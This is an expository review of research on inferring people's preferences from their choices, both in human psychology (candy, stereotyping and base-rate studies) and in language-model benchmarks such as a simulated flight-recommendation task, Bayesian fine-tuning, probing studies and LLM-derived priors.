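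A second experiment revisited an old puzzle. Lee takes a bag of candy containing X and A, passing up {B, C} and {D, E}. Rachel takes a bag containing only X, passing up {C} and {E}. Lee gave up more, which suggests a stronger liking for X, but Lee may also have wanted A. In 1974 the psychologist Darren Newtson found that people thought the person in Rachel's position liked X more, and his principles could not explain why. The Bayesian model explains the result because it treats Rachel's choice as slightly stronger evidence of liking X. If X is Rachel's favorite, she will prefer her bag to both of the others, but even if X is Lee's favorite, Lee might prefer a bag with two fairly good candies. Participants in the new experiment also judged that Rachel liked X more.

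The third experiment is most relevant to repeated choices like the three train tickets. If people always took the option they liked best, seeing Rachel make the same choice again would add no evidence about her preferences. Thirty participants compared eight pairs of cases. The two cases in each pair would provide equal evidence if the person choosing always maximized utility. In every pair, participants leaned toward the case that the softmax model favored, and they took repetition as a sign of a stronger preference. They evidently expected people to choose somewhat unpredictably.

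Participants in these experiments also knew nothing about which candies were popular, so the study couldn't show how people use a prior when they have one, as they often do outside the laboratory. The model also has a known flaw in how it treats identical options. If someone drives to work instead of taking the bus, it infers a stronger liking for driving when there is a red bus and an otherwise identical blue bus than when there is only one bus. This happens because it counts the two buses as separate rejections, which a sensible observer would not do.

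### Children and strangers

Young children make some of the same inferences. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) applied nearly the same model to several earlier experiments. In one, three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five toys of one type, such as red discs, from a box, and then chose a toy the squirrel would like. Each child did this twice, with different toys. On average, they chose the type the squirrel had taken 0.96 times out of two when the box held only that type, 1.29 times when half the toys were that type, and 1.67 times when 18% were. Random draws from the last box would produce five toys of that type about once in 5,300 tries.

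Even younger children seem to start by assuming that everyone shares their tastes. In another of the experiments, an adult showed delight at raw broccoli and disgust at crackers, then asked the child for some food. Only one of eight 14-month-olds offered broccoli, while 18 of 26 children aged 18 months did. Lucas and colleagues point out that the 14-month-olds' mistake could be reasonable, because families tend to like similar foods. A child who has seen few choices therefore has little reason to drop the simpler idea that some foods taste good to everyone. Their simulations produced a similar shift as the number of observed choices grew, but they had to invent the family's tastes and the number of meals, so the result shows only that the shift could be rational.

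Some adults still use their own preferences as a guide to other people's. In *Learning and making novel predictions about others' preferences*, Vélez, Leong and colleagues (2016) invented 32 films that differed in mood, setting and genre. Observers watched another person choose between pairs of films from one half of the set, then predicted that person's choices from the other half. When the other person was a simulation that always chose according to fixed tastes, and keywords described each film, observers were right 77% of the time. With real strangers and no keywords, they were right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

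The observers' 57% was close to the 59% that a softmax model got when trained on the same choices. Much of the difficulty therefore probably lay in the strangers' choices, which were erratic or depended on things other than the three features. The observers had dozens of choices to learn from, far more than three train-ticket choices.

Vélez and colleagues then examined what observers based their predictions on. Many appeared to rely entirely on the stranger's earlier choices, a smaller group appeared to rely entirely on their own taste in films, and others fell in between. The method can't separate these strategies when observer and stranger like the same films, so the exact numbers in each group are uncertain. The candy experiments left open what people use when they lack a prior about a stranger, and these results suggest that some use their own preferences.

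### When people also know the group

The prior can also come from a group label. In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) asked almost 900 people to imagine a man and a woman at the same hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. Participants first gave the probability that each was the doctor. Some then learned that the man had performed surgery, others that the woman had, and all gave the probability again. They also estimated how many doctors and how many nurses perform surgery. The estimate for nurses need not be zero, since some nurses remove skin cancers.

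From each person's own estimates, the researchers worked out what Bayes' rule implied that person should have answered.

| | Man | Woman | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before learning about the surgery | 68.7% | 29.6% | 39 points |
| After, by Bayes' rule | 87.7% | 72.2% | 15 points |
| After, as participants answered | 86.4% | 78.0% | 8 points |

Learning about the surgery reduced the effect of sex on participants' answers, measured as a correlation, from 0.50 to 0.12. The answers came close to Bayes' rule, as Cao and colleagues stress, but participants gave sex less weight than their own estimates implied. The same thing happened in a version about a man or a woman who had talked to air traffic control during a flight. Bayes' rule gave a 31-point gap between the man's and the woman's probability of being the pilot, while participants' answers gave a 22-point gap.

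In this experiment, agreement with Bayes' rule means only that people's answers were consistent with their other beliefs. Someone who badly misjudged how many doctors are women could agree with the rule perfectly and still be stereotyping.

People reacted very differently when somebody else made the same judgment. In another of the studies, 199 participants read that a man and a woman had each performed surgery, and 93% said the two were equally likely to be doctors. They then rated someone who had said the man was more likely, giving this person an average of 2.3 out of 7 for fairness, justice, accuracy and intelligence, below the midpoint of 4. In a further study, participants who had 30 cents to share gave an average of 4 cents to a person who made this judgment and 10 cents to one who said the man and woman were equally likely.

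In the final study, 348 people did both tasks, first giving their own probabilities for the pilot and later judging someone else's statement about the doctor. Even the harshest critics of that statement had put the man's chance of being the pilot about ten points above the woman's, so asking people whether they would treat a man and a woman alike is a poor way to find out whether they do. This may not be simple hypocrisy, because participants may have reasoned that a person who volunteers such a remark is more likely to be sexist than to be reasoning from statistics, which is itself a judgment from base rates. Their disapproval also depended on the job, and they were close to neutral about someone who said the same of butchers, firefighters or construction workers.

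### How far individual evidence displaces the stereotype

Early theories held that people judge others mainly by social category. A later theory held that they rely mainly on what they know about the individual, and a large meta-analysis of people's openly stated judgments supported it. In *Making Sense*, Thagard and Kunda (1997) treat forming an impression as a search for coherence among the concepts that apply to a person. On this kind of account, "woman" and "performed surgery" both constrain the impression, and the mind looks for the impression that best fits both.

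How much evidence about an individual should override assumptions based on their group depends on how diagnostic that evidence is. Performing surgery strongly suggests that someone is a doctor. Cao and his co-authors told other participants about someone who had given CPR, which should leave the prior roughly unchanged because doctors and nurses both do it. Across conditions, people's answers did respond to how diagnostic they thought the behavior was. An average over many studies will therefore depend partly on how strong the individual evidence was in each.

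People can also give the individual evidence too much weight. *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias* reviews the lawyer–engineer problem, in which participants learn how many lawyers and engineers are in a group, read a description of one member and judge that person's profession. They tend to follow the description and apparently ignore the numbers. Because the description resembles the popular image of one of the professions, they are relying on a stereotype while neglecting a group statistic. They make this mistake much less often if they watch the person being picked at random from the group or do the picking themselves.

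Whether people appear to stereotype can also depend on how their beliefs are measured. *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment* compared participants' stated beliefs with their implicit beliefs, which psychologists measure indirectly instead of asking. Once participants had learned the facts about two individuals, their stated beliefs followed those facts, whether or not the facts fit gender stereotypes. Their implicit beliefs did not change when the facts contradicted the stereotype. When both individuals were men, so gender could not favor either one, both kinds of belief followed the facts.

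People's stated judgments can also be wrong. If a user has convincingly explained why they take the train, the usual reasons of people their age should no longer affect what we infer about them. Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2017), in *Statistically inaccurate and morally unfair judgements via base rate intrusion*, studied cases like this, where the facts about an individual make the group's base rate irrelevant and the fair answer is also the accurate one. The base rate still influenced people's judgments, making them less fair and less accurate.

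## Tests with simulated users whose preferences are known

When an assistant misjudges a real person, it is hard to tell whether the assistant reasoned badly or the person's choices revealed too little. With simulated users, researchers can tell the difference, because they set the preferences themselves and can calculate the best possible guess after each choice.

### The flight task

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had language models recommend flights to simulated users. Each flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, all converted to numbers between 0 and 1. Each user has a weight for each feature. A weight of −1 is a strong preference for low values, such as a low price, −0.5 is a weak one, 0 is indifference, and 0.5 and 1 are preferences for high values. The user scores each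 flight by this formula and takes the one with the highest score:

score = w₁ × departure time + w₂ × duration + w₃ × stops + w₄ × price

Five possible weights for each of four features make 625 combinations. Leaving out the user who is indifferent to everything gives 624 users.

A session has five rounds. In each round, the model sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the user chose. In one example, the options are a flight of 10 hours 15 minutes with two stops for $100, a nonstop flight of 4 hours 24 minutes for $750, and a flight of 7 hours 13 minutes with one stop for $370. A user who takes the $750 flight doesn't care only about saving money, but may want a short trip, no stops, or even a high price. Separating these possibilities takes further rounds with different trade-offs. After each round, the researchers also asked the model for recommendations on 100 new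 sets of three flights, without telling it how it did. Its accuracy is the percentage of these sets where it picked the user's favorite, and random guessing would get 33%.

For comparison, the researchers built a program called the Bayesian assistant. It starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely and, after each round, rules out those who would have chosen differently. It then averages the weights of the users who remain and recommends the flight that scores highest on those averages.

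| Assistant | After round 1 | After round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian assistant | 58% | 81% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| People | 39% | 47% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 37% |

Even the Bayesian assistant was still wrong about one time in five after the last round, because several possible sets of preferences fitted the evidence. Llama 3 70B (the number before "B" is the model's size in billions of weights) gained 13 points over the five rounds. The smallest models gained almost nothing and were barely better than chance after five choices.

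The figures for people come from 720 participants who played the assistant for 48 of the users. Participants improved more than most of the models but still did far worse than the Bayesian assistant. Human inference looked better in the candy experiments, but there the researchers averaged many people's rankings, and each choice raised a question about only one candy.

### Where the models went wrong

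Qiu and colleagues tried several ways to improve Gemma 2 9B's accuracy without retraining the model. Accuracy rose from 37% to 39% when they instructed it to reason step by step. Accuracy was 36% when they gave it the raw numbers instead of descriptions such as "2 hr 30 min", so trouble reading the descriptions wasn't the cause of the low accuracy. With 30 rounds of evidence instead of five, accuracy was still 37%.

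The simulated user also asked the model direct questions, such as "on a scale of 1 to 5, what is my preference for price?" The researchers then calculated which flight the model's answers implied. For Gemma 2 9B, the implied flight was right 48% of the time, 11 percentage points more often than the model's own recommendations, so the model had inferred something about the user that it didn't use when recommending flights.

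In another test, the prompt included the Bayesian assistant's conclusions about the user. The flight implied by Gemma's answers was now right 62% of the time, but its direct recommendations were right only 38% of the time. Much of the failure therefore came after the inference, when the model had to apply known preferences to new flights, though a developer who saw only the recommendations would probably have blamed the inference.

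van Steenkiste and Linzen say that without special training, models often fall back on simple rules such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. The detailed results support this for some models more than others. Before seeing any choices, Gemini 1.5 Pro expected users to prefer cheap, short and early flights. Gemma 2 9B expected most users to have no preference about anything except the number of stops. The paper's clearest example of favoring the cheapest flight actually involves people. The user in that example didn't care about price at all, yet in two of the three rounds shown, most of the human participants picked the cheapest flight.

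A model tends to be less accurate for users who differ from what it expects. After five rounds, Gemma's accuracy fell by about 10 percentage points for each unit of distance between a user's weights and its prior, on a scale that ran to about 2. The Bayesian assistant showed almost no such pattern, so five choices should have been enough for Gemma to correct most of a wrong first impression. These tests didn't involve groups, but shrinking estimates too far toward a group average harms unusual members in the same way.

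### Learning from an uncertain teacher

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three of the smaller models, training them further on 6,240 five-round sessions, ten for each user. In one version of the training, the assistant in the sessions always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, called *Bayesian teaching*, the sessions used the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes.

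The table gives accuracy after the final round. The models were trained only on flights, so the hotel and shopping results show whether what they learned carried over.

| Task and model | Before fine-tuning | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flights: Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights: Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights: Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
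| Hotels: Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels: Llama 3 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Hotels: Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Shopping: Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Shopping: Llama 3 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Shopping: Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

Models trained on a Bayesian assistant's guesses, which are often wrong, do better than models trained on answers that are always correct. Suppose two users have made the same choice so far, one because they want a short flight and the other because they want no stops. Training on correct answers shows the model the same conversation twice, followed by two different answers, and nothing in the conversation explains the difference. The Bayesian assistant gives the same answer both times because its answer depends only on the conversation, so the model can learn how to get from the evidence to the guess.

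The researchers also ruled out two other explanations for the improvement. Gemma reached only 45% when trained on correct answers with 40% replaced by random wrong ones, so the improvement didn't come just from mistakes in the training data that stopped the model from memorizing answers. The improvement also didn't depend on the Bayesian assistant passing on its correct prior that all users were equally common. When the researchers gave the assistant a prior opposite to Gemma's own, which was wrong for these users, the resulting model still reached 66%.

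The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task, with four features and hidden weights. The shopping task is harder because it uses real products with long descriptions and users with goals such as a machine-washable shirt in size XL. Models trained directly on shopping reached 81% to 84%, so training on flights closed only part of the gap. The flight-trained models applied their skill to new users in both tasks. None had to use a person's choice of flights to pick a hotel for the same person, as an assistant with three of someone's train tickets would have to.

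Fine-tuning improved both Gemma's and Llama's recommendations and their descriptions of users' preferences. After Bayesian teaching, the flights implied by their stated beliefs were right 72% of the time, up from 48% for Gemma and 47% for Llama. Qwen's recommendations became 31 percentage points more accurate, but the flights implied by its stated beliefs were right only 36% of the time, about as often as before. So a model could recommend flights well and still describe the user's preferences inaccurately.

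### Beliefs inside the tuned models

A model can give good recommendations without representing the user's preferences, for example by copying patterns from earlier rounds. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*, looked inside the models from the flight study, mainly Gemma, to see what the fine-tuning had changed. The version trained on Bayesian guesses matched the Bayesian assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, while the version trained on correct answers matched it 69% of the time.

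Linear probes are simple formulas fitted to read a quantity from a model's internal activity. From the middle of the series of layers in which a language model processes text, the probes could recover approximately what the Bayesian assistant believed about the user, both before and after the latest choice. They recovered these beliefs more accurately from the model trained on the Bayesian assistant's guesses than from the one trained on correct answers, and hardly at all from the original Gemma.

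But a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. So the researchers changed the model's beliefs to see whether its recommendations changed too. They averaged the internal activity from 500 conversations with, for example, the strongest evidence that the user preferred short flights, and blended that average into the model's activity during other conversations. If the model's recommendations depend on its beliefs, they should change when the Bayesian assistant's would, and otherwise stay the same. A model that never changed its recommendation would score 50% on this test. The model trained on Bayesian guesses scored 77%, while the model trained on correct answers scored 52%, even though the probes had found beliefs in that model too. Blending in random activity of the same strength had almost no effect.

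The 77% result is for Gemma. The effect was weaker in Llama and close to absent in Qwen, the model whose stated beliefs hadn't improved. A model can therefore recommend well and hold beliefs about the user that a probe can find, without those beliefs controlling its recommendations. Someone who reads an assistant's internal activity to check its user model may find beliefs that have little to do with what it recommends.

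In another test, the researchers used an exact formula to choose flights based on the beliefs decoded from each model. This improved agreement with the Bayesian assistant by 2 points for the model trained on Bayesian guesses and by 9 points for the other. The model trained on Bayesian guesses was already making nearly full use of its beliefs, and most of its remaining errors came from inaccuracies in those beliefs.

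Tsvilodub and colleagues also report that the tuned models are more decisive than the Bayesian assistant. The model trained on Bayesian guesses gave its chosen flight an average probability of 74%, and the one trained on correct answers gave 72%, compared with 46% for the assistant. The 46% comes from putting the assistant's scores through the softmax rule with β set to 1, and a β of about 4 would have matched the models much better. The assistant picks the user's favorite flight 81% of the time, so 46% badly understates its chance of being right, and the gap alone doesn't show that the tuned models are overconfident.

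A fairer test compares each model's probability with its own accuracy. In the flight study, Gemma was right 76% of the time after training on Bayesian guesses and 61% after training on correct answers. The test flights differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the first model's average confidence was about right and the second's was about 11 percentage points too high. The first model's uncertainty was also more appropriate, with a correlation of 0.61 with the Bayesian assistant's, compared with 0.30 for the second.

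### Coin flips

Some research reports much better results for untrained models. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave small open models a series of coin flip results and measured the probability they assigned to heads on the next flip. Every model started out expecting too many heads. Versions that hadn't been trained to follow instructions still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% when told that the coin was biased. Showing the models actual flips worked better, and as few as three made a clear difference. The researchers conclude that the models update roughly as Bayes' rule requires and that most of their errors come from bad priors.

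That conclusion needs a qualification, because in one test the models gave recent evidence more weight than older evidence. The coin landed heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50. Ordinary Bayesian updating, which counts all flips equally, didn't match the models' predictions. Multiplying the weight of all earlier flips by a constant, γ, each time a new one arrived gave a better match. The best value was 0.88 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. For the version trained to follow instructions it was 0.47, so a flip from three flips earlier counted only a tenth as much as the latest. Some forgetting makes sense when a coin changes halfway through, but an assistant that forgot this fast would infer a user's values mostly from their last two choices.

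The coin and flight results are compatible because the tasks require different things. With a coin, the evidence and the prediction are both flips, so a model can do well by roughly repeating the frequencies it has seen. To predict flight choices, a model must infer which preference weights would make someone choose one flight over the other two, then apply those weights to flights it hasn't seen. A model could update well on coin flips and still be unable to estimate the probability that a user who dislikes stops would choose a given flight, which is the likelihood term in Bayes' rule.

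*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested the same seven models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, on both kinds of task. With coins, the small models changed their predictions too little, and the large ones often changed them too much, pushing them toward 0% or 100%. In another task, the models saw up to 50 film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, with neutral labels in place of titles so that knowledge of films wouldn't help. Larger models were better at identifying the type. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match with Bayes' rule and 100 is the worst possible, the error in the probabilities they gave to the types fell from 61 for the smallest Llama to 45 for the largest. But the error in the probabilities they gave to the user's possible ratings of a new film rose from 28 to 53. Some error was unavoidable because the Bayesian calculation used more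 detailed information than the models received, but that doesn't explain why the two errors moved in opposite directions.

As with Gemma's flights, models learned something about simulated patients but failed to use it. Some of the patients exaggerated their symptoms or played them down. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models assigned a probability of about 80% to the patient's true style of reporting, but their judgments of how urgent the case was hardly improved as the conversation went on.

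### Newer models

The models in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026, and most answered without reasoning at length first. Newer models do much better on related problems. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) had models identify fictional proteins from the results of fictional experiments, given the starting probabilities. Models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered directly. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, calculated the posterior exactly in the simpler cases and stayed accurate over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they came close to the right answer even where no exact formula exists.

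Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separated errors of belief from errors of decision, which the flight task mixes together. Their models studied a table of past cases, estimated the probability of an outcome in a new case, and separately chose an action whose costs the researchers had spelled out. The total regret is the extra expected cost of the model's action compared with the best one, and it has two parts:

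total regret = belief loss + optimization residual

Belief loss is the extra loss expected when a decision follows the model's stated probability instead of the correct one. The residual is the loss added or removed when the model's decision doesn't follow its own stated probability. Suppose that acting is worthwhile only above 70% and the correct probability is 80%. If the model's stated probability is 60% and it doesn't act, there is a belief loss and no residual. If its stated probability is 80% and it doesn't act, the whole loss is residual. If its stated probability is 60% and it acts anyway, the negative residual cancels the belief loss, so the total loss is zero even though the model's belief was wrong.

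When the cases had no features or only one, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no regret with their reasoning modes on. With three or five features, they had some regret, mostly belief loss. GPT-5.5 without reasoning had large residuals even in the easy cases, and when the researchers told it the probability, it still picked an action that didn't fit that probability about one time in nine. When the researchers trained smaller models, rewarding accurate beliefs didn't necessarily improve decisions, and rewarding good decisions improved decisions but not beliefs.

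Given these results, the flight scores of 37% to 58% are probably weak evidence of what the best current assistants could do on the same task. A reasoning model that can run code could list all 624 users and cross off the ones that each choice rules out, as the Bayesian assistant does. Real users' preferences are harder to infer because nobody supplies a list of the possibilities. Someone looking at three train tickets has to think of the employer's travel rule before they can give it a probability. Sun and colleagues may have seen a similar difficulty. Belief loss fell when they scored the models against a different rule for how the features affect the outcome, so the models may have reasoned correctly from a wrong assumption about how the data was generated.

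An assistant can also question the user before making a recommendation. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a version of the flight task with eight features. For each possible question, their method has the model predict the answers, estimates how much they would improve the final recommendation on average, and subtracts a penalty for bothering the user. The assistant asks the best question if the result is positive and otherwise makes its recommendation. Across the flight task and three others, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the method depends on the model's own probabilities, so an assistant that is overconfident in its guess will make its recommendation without asking.

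### What simulated users leave out

The simulated users have very different preferences from real travelers. Of the 624 users, 250 prefer more expensive flights, and 40 prefer flights that are longer, more expensive and have more stops. Knowledge of what real travelers tend to want puts a model at a disadvantage here, though it would help with most real customers. The simulated users also have no age, nationality or job, so the task can't test whether a model would give such facts too much weight.

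Qiu and colleagues also tested the models on 500 real people, who stated their preferences about flights and then chose one flight from each of five sets of three. The original models did well from the start, apparently because most people want similar things, such as a low price, but only the fine-tuned models improved as they saw more choices. All the assistants were less accurate with people than the tuned models had been with simulated users, because people's choices didn't always match the preferences they had just stated.

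The Bayesian assistant did worse with these people than the models trained to imitate it. It is optimal only for the users it was designed for. It assumes that users never make a mistake (an infinite β in the softmax rule), so a single careless choice makes it permanently rule out the user's true preferences. The fine-tuned Gemma also outperformed it when simulated users chose a flight other than their favorite between 10% and 60% of the time.

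Fixed weights also leave out much of how people choose. A traveler may not care about price below €200 and refuse to pay more than €300, or may mind a stop only when traveling with children. A weighted sum of four features can't represent either preference. The weights also never change, so the simulated user can't come to like night flights or reconsider flying.

A simulated user's weights describe preferences with no values behind them. A real person with a weight of −1 on price might be short of money, disapprove of waste or be spending a charity's funds, but a simulated user has no reason for its weight.

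## Tests against recorded human choices and judgments

Researchers can't observe a real person's preference weights directly, but they can compare a model's guess with what the person chose or with what human observers inferred from the same choices. A model can match the observers' inferences very closely but predict the person's own choices much less accurately.

### Gambles and candy

Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, made both comparisons with five models from 2024. The first used records of people's choices in 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles. A problem might offer $40 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. The second option has an expected value (average payoff over many plays) of $50, so someone who cared only about average winnings would take it. But people tend to avoid risk when they have a fair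 chance of winning and to seek it when the chance is small, as with lottery tickets.

The models predicted what a participant would choose, either immediately or after reasoning step by step. The table shows how well their predictions correlated with participants' actual choices and with always choosing the option with the higher expected value.

| Model | People, at once | People, after reasoning | Rule, at once | Rule, after reasoning |
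| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Not tested | 0.58 | Not tested | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

People's real choices correlated with the rule at only 0.48, while GPT-4o's predictions correlated with it at 0.94, so GPT-4o expected people to calculate far more than they do. Reasoning brought the predictions somewhat closer to people's choices and much closer to the rule. Results were similar when the researchers asked for the share of people who would pick each option. When they asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, its predictions were less rational and closer to the humans' real choices.

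The correlation of 0.61 is better than it looks, because the models almost always gave the same answer to the same problem after reasoning, and a yes-or-no prediction can't correlate perfectly with choices that split 60 to 40. GPT-4o also predicted people's choices better than the rule alone would have, so its occasional departures from the rule carried some information about those choices.

For the second comparison, the language models compared the 47 choices from Jern and colleagues' candy and shock experiment two at a time, for a total of 1,081 pairs, and the researchers turned the results into a ranking. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average ranking for candy and 0.87 for shocks. For shocks, its correlation with the better of two Bayesian models was only 0.74, so its ranking was closer to people's than to the Bayesian model's,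 and it may use some of the same shortcuts people do.

Liu and colleagues explain both results this way: people expect others to be more rational than they really are, and the models seem to have the same bias. A model can therefore agree with human observers about someone and still be wrong about that person. The 0.97 figure doesn't rule this out, because it measures agreement between the models and human observers, and there was no record of the choosers' real tastes to check either against.

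Suppose a traveler pays €30 extra for a ticket that refunds €200 if they cancel. They might be almost certain to go but hate the thought of losing €200. In that case, the purchase would be evidence of how much they value security, which could matter when they choose a mortgage. An observer who assumes that people maximize expected value would miss this and conclude that the traveler sees at least a 15% chance of canceling. Other observers may well find that conclusion convincing.

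The explanation has two weak points. First, the candy choices involved no probabilities, and the human rankings fitted a softmax model, which allows for inconsistent choices, so agreeing with those rankings doesn't require a belief that people are perfectly rational. Second, the researchers didn't have people predict the gamble choices. They cite a 2006 experiment by Faro and Rottenstreich in which people also predicted that others' risky choices would be closer to expected value than they were. A human adviser might have made the same mistake as GPT-4o, though we can't tell how large it would have been.

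### Newer models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave gambles to 20 models, including GPT-5.1, and to 360 people. The choices of the leading reasoning models had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with the expected-value rule, while those of the leading conversational models stayed below 0.5. None of these models had a correlation above 0.42 with people. The researchers compared related open models and traced the difference between the two groups to training in mathematical reasoning. The low correlations with people are partly due to the study's design, which used only three basic pairs of gambles, chosen to bring out people's departures from the rule. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), which used a broader set of gambles, GPT-5.2 chose the gamble over a sure option 99% of the time when the gamble had the higher expected value and 3% of the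 time when it had the lower.

In both studies the models made their own choices, and a model could follow the rule in those choices yet still correctly predict that people don't. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to repeating the original test. It asked 45 models to predict how people's answers would split in 20 datasets, including the same collection of gambles. On its scale, 100 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than assuming an even split. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 41 overall. Models did worse on gambles and moral dilemmas than on opinion surveys, and letting Claude reason first lowered its overall score slightly, to 39. Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning is too rational to imitate people, who often use rules of thumb.

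*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) found that GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, simulated people as more risk-averse than they really were. This differs from the error of assuming that people follow the expected-value rule, because someone who follows that rule is neither averse to risk nor drawn to it. In this study, the reasoning model was the more accurate of the two.

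### Turning stated trade-offs into a prior

If models are unreliable at predicting choices, one option is to ask them only for a starting estimate and leave the rest to a statistical program. *Agentic-Priors* does this, whereas Bayesian teaching trained the language model itself to update its estimates.

One of its datasets is a Swiss survey about the Swissmetro, a proposed underground magnetic train. The prompt describes a traveler, for example a woman aged 39 to 54 who commutes in second class and pays her own fare. The language model estimates how many francs she would pay to save an hour of travel. It also estimates how much more she would pay for an ordinary train, or for a car, than for the Swissmetro if the trips took the same time.

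The program converts these amounts into the weights of a softmax model. If the language model's answer is 30 francs an hour, each minute counts as half a franc, and a train that is 40 minutes faster is as attractive as one that is 20 francs cheaper. One standard deviation of the prices in the survey counts as one unit of utility. If that is 50 francs, a saving of 20 francs is worth 0.4 units, and a train that is 40 minutes faster than an otherwise identical one has a 60% chance of being chosen under the softmax rule.

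The prior over the woman's possible weights is bell-shaped and centered on the converted amounts, with the same spread for every weight. Bayes' rule then updates it after each choice. If she turns down the faster train to save 10 francs, weights that imply a low value of time become more probable.

The researchers tested this on seven datasets, with 100 people from each. The London data records real trips, and the others record hypothetical choices in surveys. The table shows how often each method predicted a person's choice correctly before it was given any of their other choices. The uninformed prior assumes nothing about what people like. In the direct method, the same language model predicts the choice directly from the person's characteristics. The last column shows results from a statistical model fitted to the choices and characteristics of hundreds of other people in the same survey.

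| Dataset | Uninformed prior | Prior from task alone | Prior from task and person | Direct prediction | Survey of others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swissmetro | 25.8% | 55.8% | 62.5% | 56.7% | 70.3% |
| London trips | 21.6% | 46.8% | 61.9% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Cars, US | 33.6% | 56.5% | 52.3% | 47.6% | 64.1% |
| Cars, China | 36.3% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 41.6% | 50.1% |
| Electric cars | 48.5% | 55.9% | 53.5% | 49.4% | 66.0% |
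| Beer | 35.1% | 40.6% | 48.2% | 48.3% | 54.0% |
| Credit cards | 51.0% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 56.1% | 74.5% |

With the person's characteristics included, the language model's prior beat the uninformed one by 5 to 40 percentage points. The two largest gains, for London and the Swissmetro, are somewhat inflated because the uninformed prior favored options with extreme times or prices and so did worse than chance. Measured against chance, the gains would be about 37 points for London and 28 for the Swissmetro.

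Direct prediction was up to 18 points less accurate than the prior and never significantly better. Adding a person's earlier choices to the prompt didn't close the gap, and on four of the datasets direct prediction fell further behind as choices came in, by up to 17 points. This resembles the flight task, where Gemma's answers about a user's preferences implied better recommendations than the ones it made. These tests used Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, with its reasoning mode off, so a stronger model might be better at direct prediction.

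The prior's lead over the uninformed one also faded quickly. In the London, electric car and beer data, its lead in accuracy disappeared after a single observed choice.

### What the prior is worth

The researchers also asked how many people a company would have to survey to get an equally good prior. They measured quality by log-loss, a score that penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The answer was between about 6 and 40 people:

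| Dataset | Surveyed people the prior is worth |
| --- | --- |
| Beer | 38 |
| London trips | 18 |
| Electric cars | 18 |
| Credit cards | 12 |
| Swissmetro | 10 |
| Cars, US | 7 |
| Cars, China | 6 |

Measured by accuracy, the prior matched data from about six people at most, except for beer, where it matched data from about 65. The figure for Chinese car buyers is also less impressive than it seems, because the language model's prior had a worse log-loss than the uninformed one and beat only very small surveys, which produced badly overconfident estimates.

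The prior is equivalent to so few survey respondents because even a small survey gives a good estimate of people's average preferences. On every dataset, the average from a survey of 25 or more people was at least as good as the language model's. The amounts a model states may also be unreliable. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) warns that such judgments depend on how the question is asked and which model answers. It recommends checking them against real people's judgments where possible.

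On most datasets, a prior based only on a description of the task was worth survey data from almost as many people as a prior that also used the person's characteristics. The exceptions were the Swissmetro dataset, where leaving out the characteristics reduced the prior's worth from 10 people to 6, and the beer dataset, where it fell from 38 to 22. The language model therefore contributed mostly general knowledge, such as that travelers dislike delays and cardholders dislike fees.

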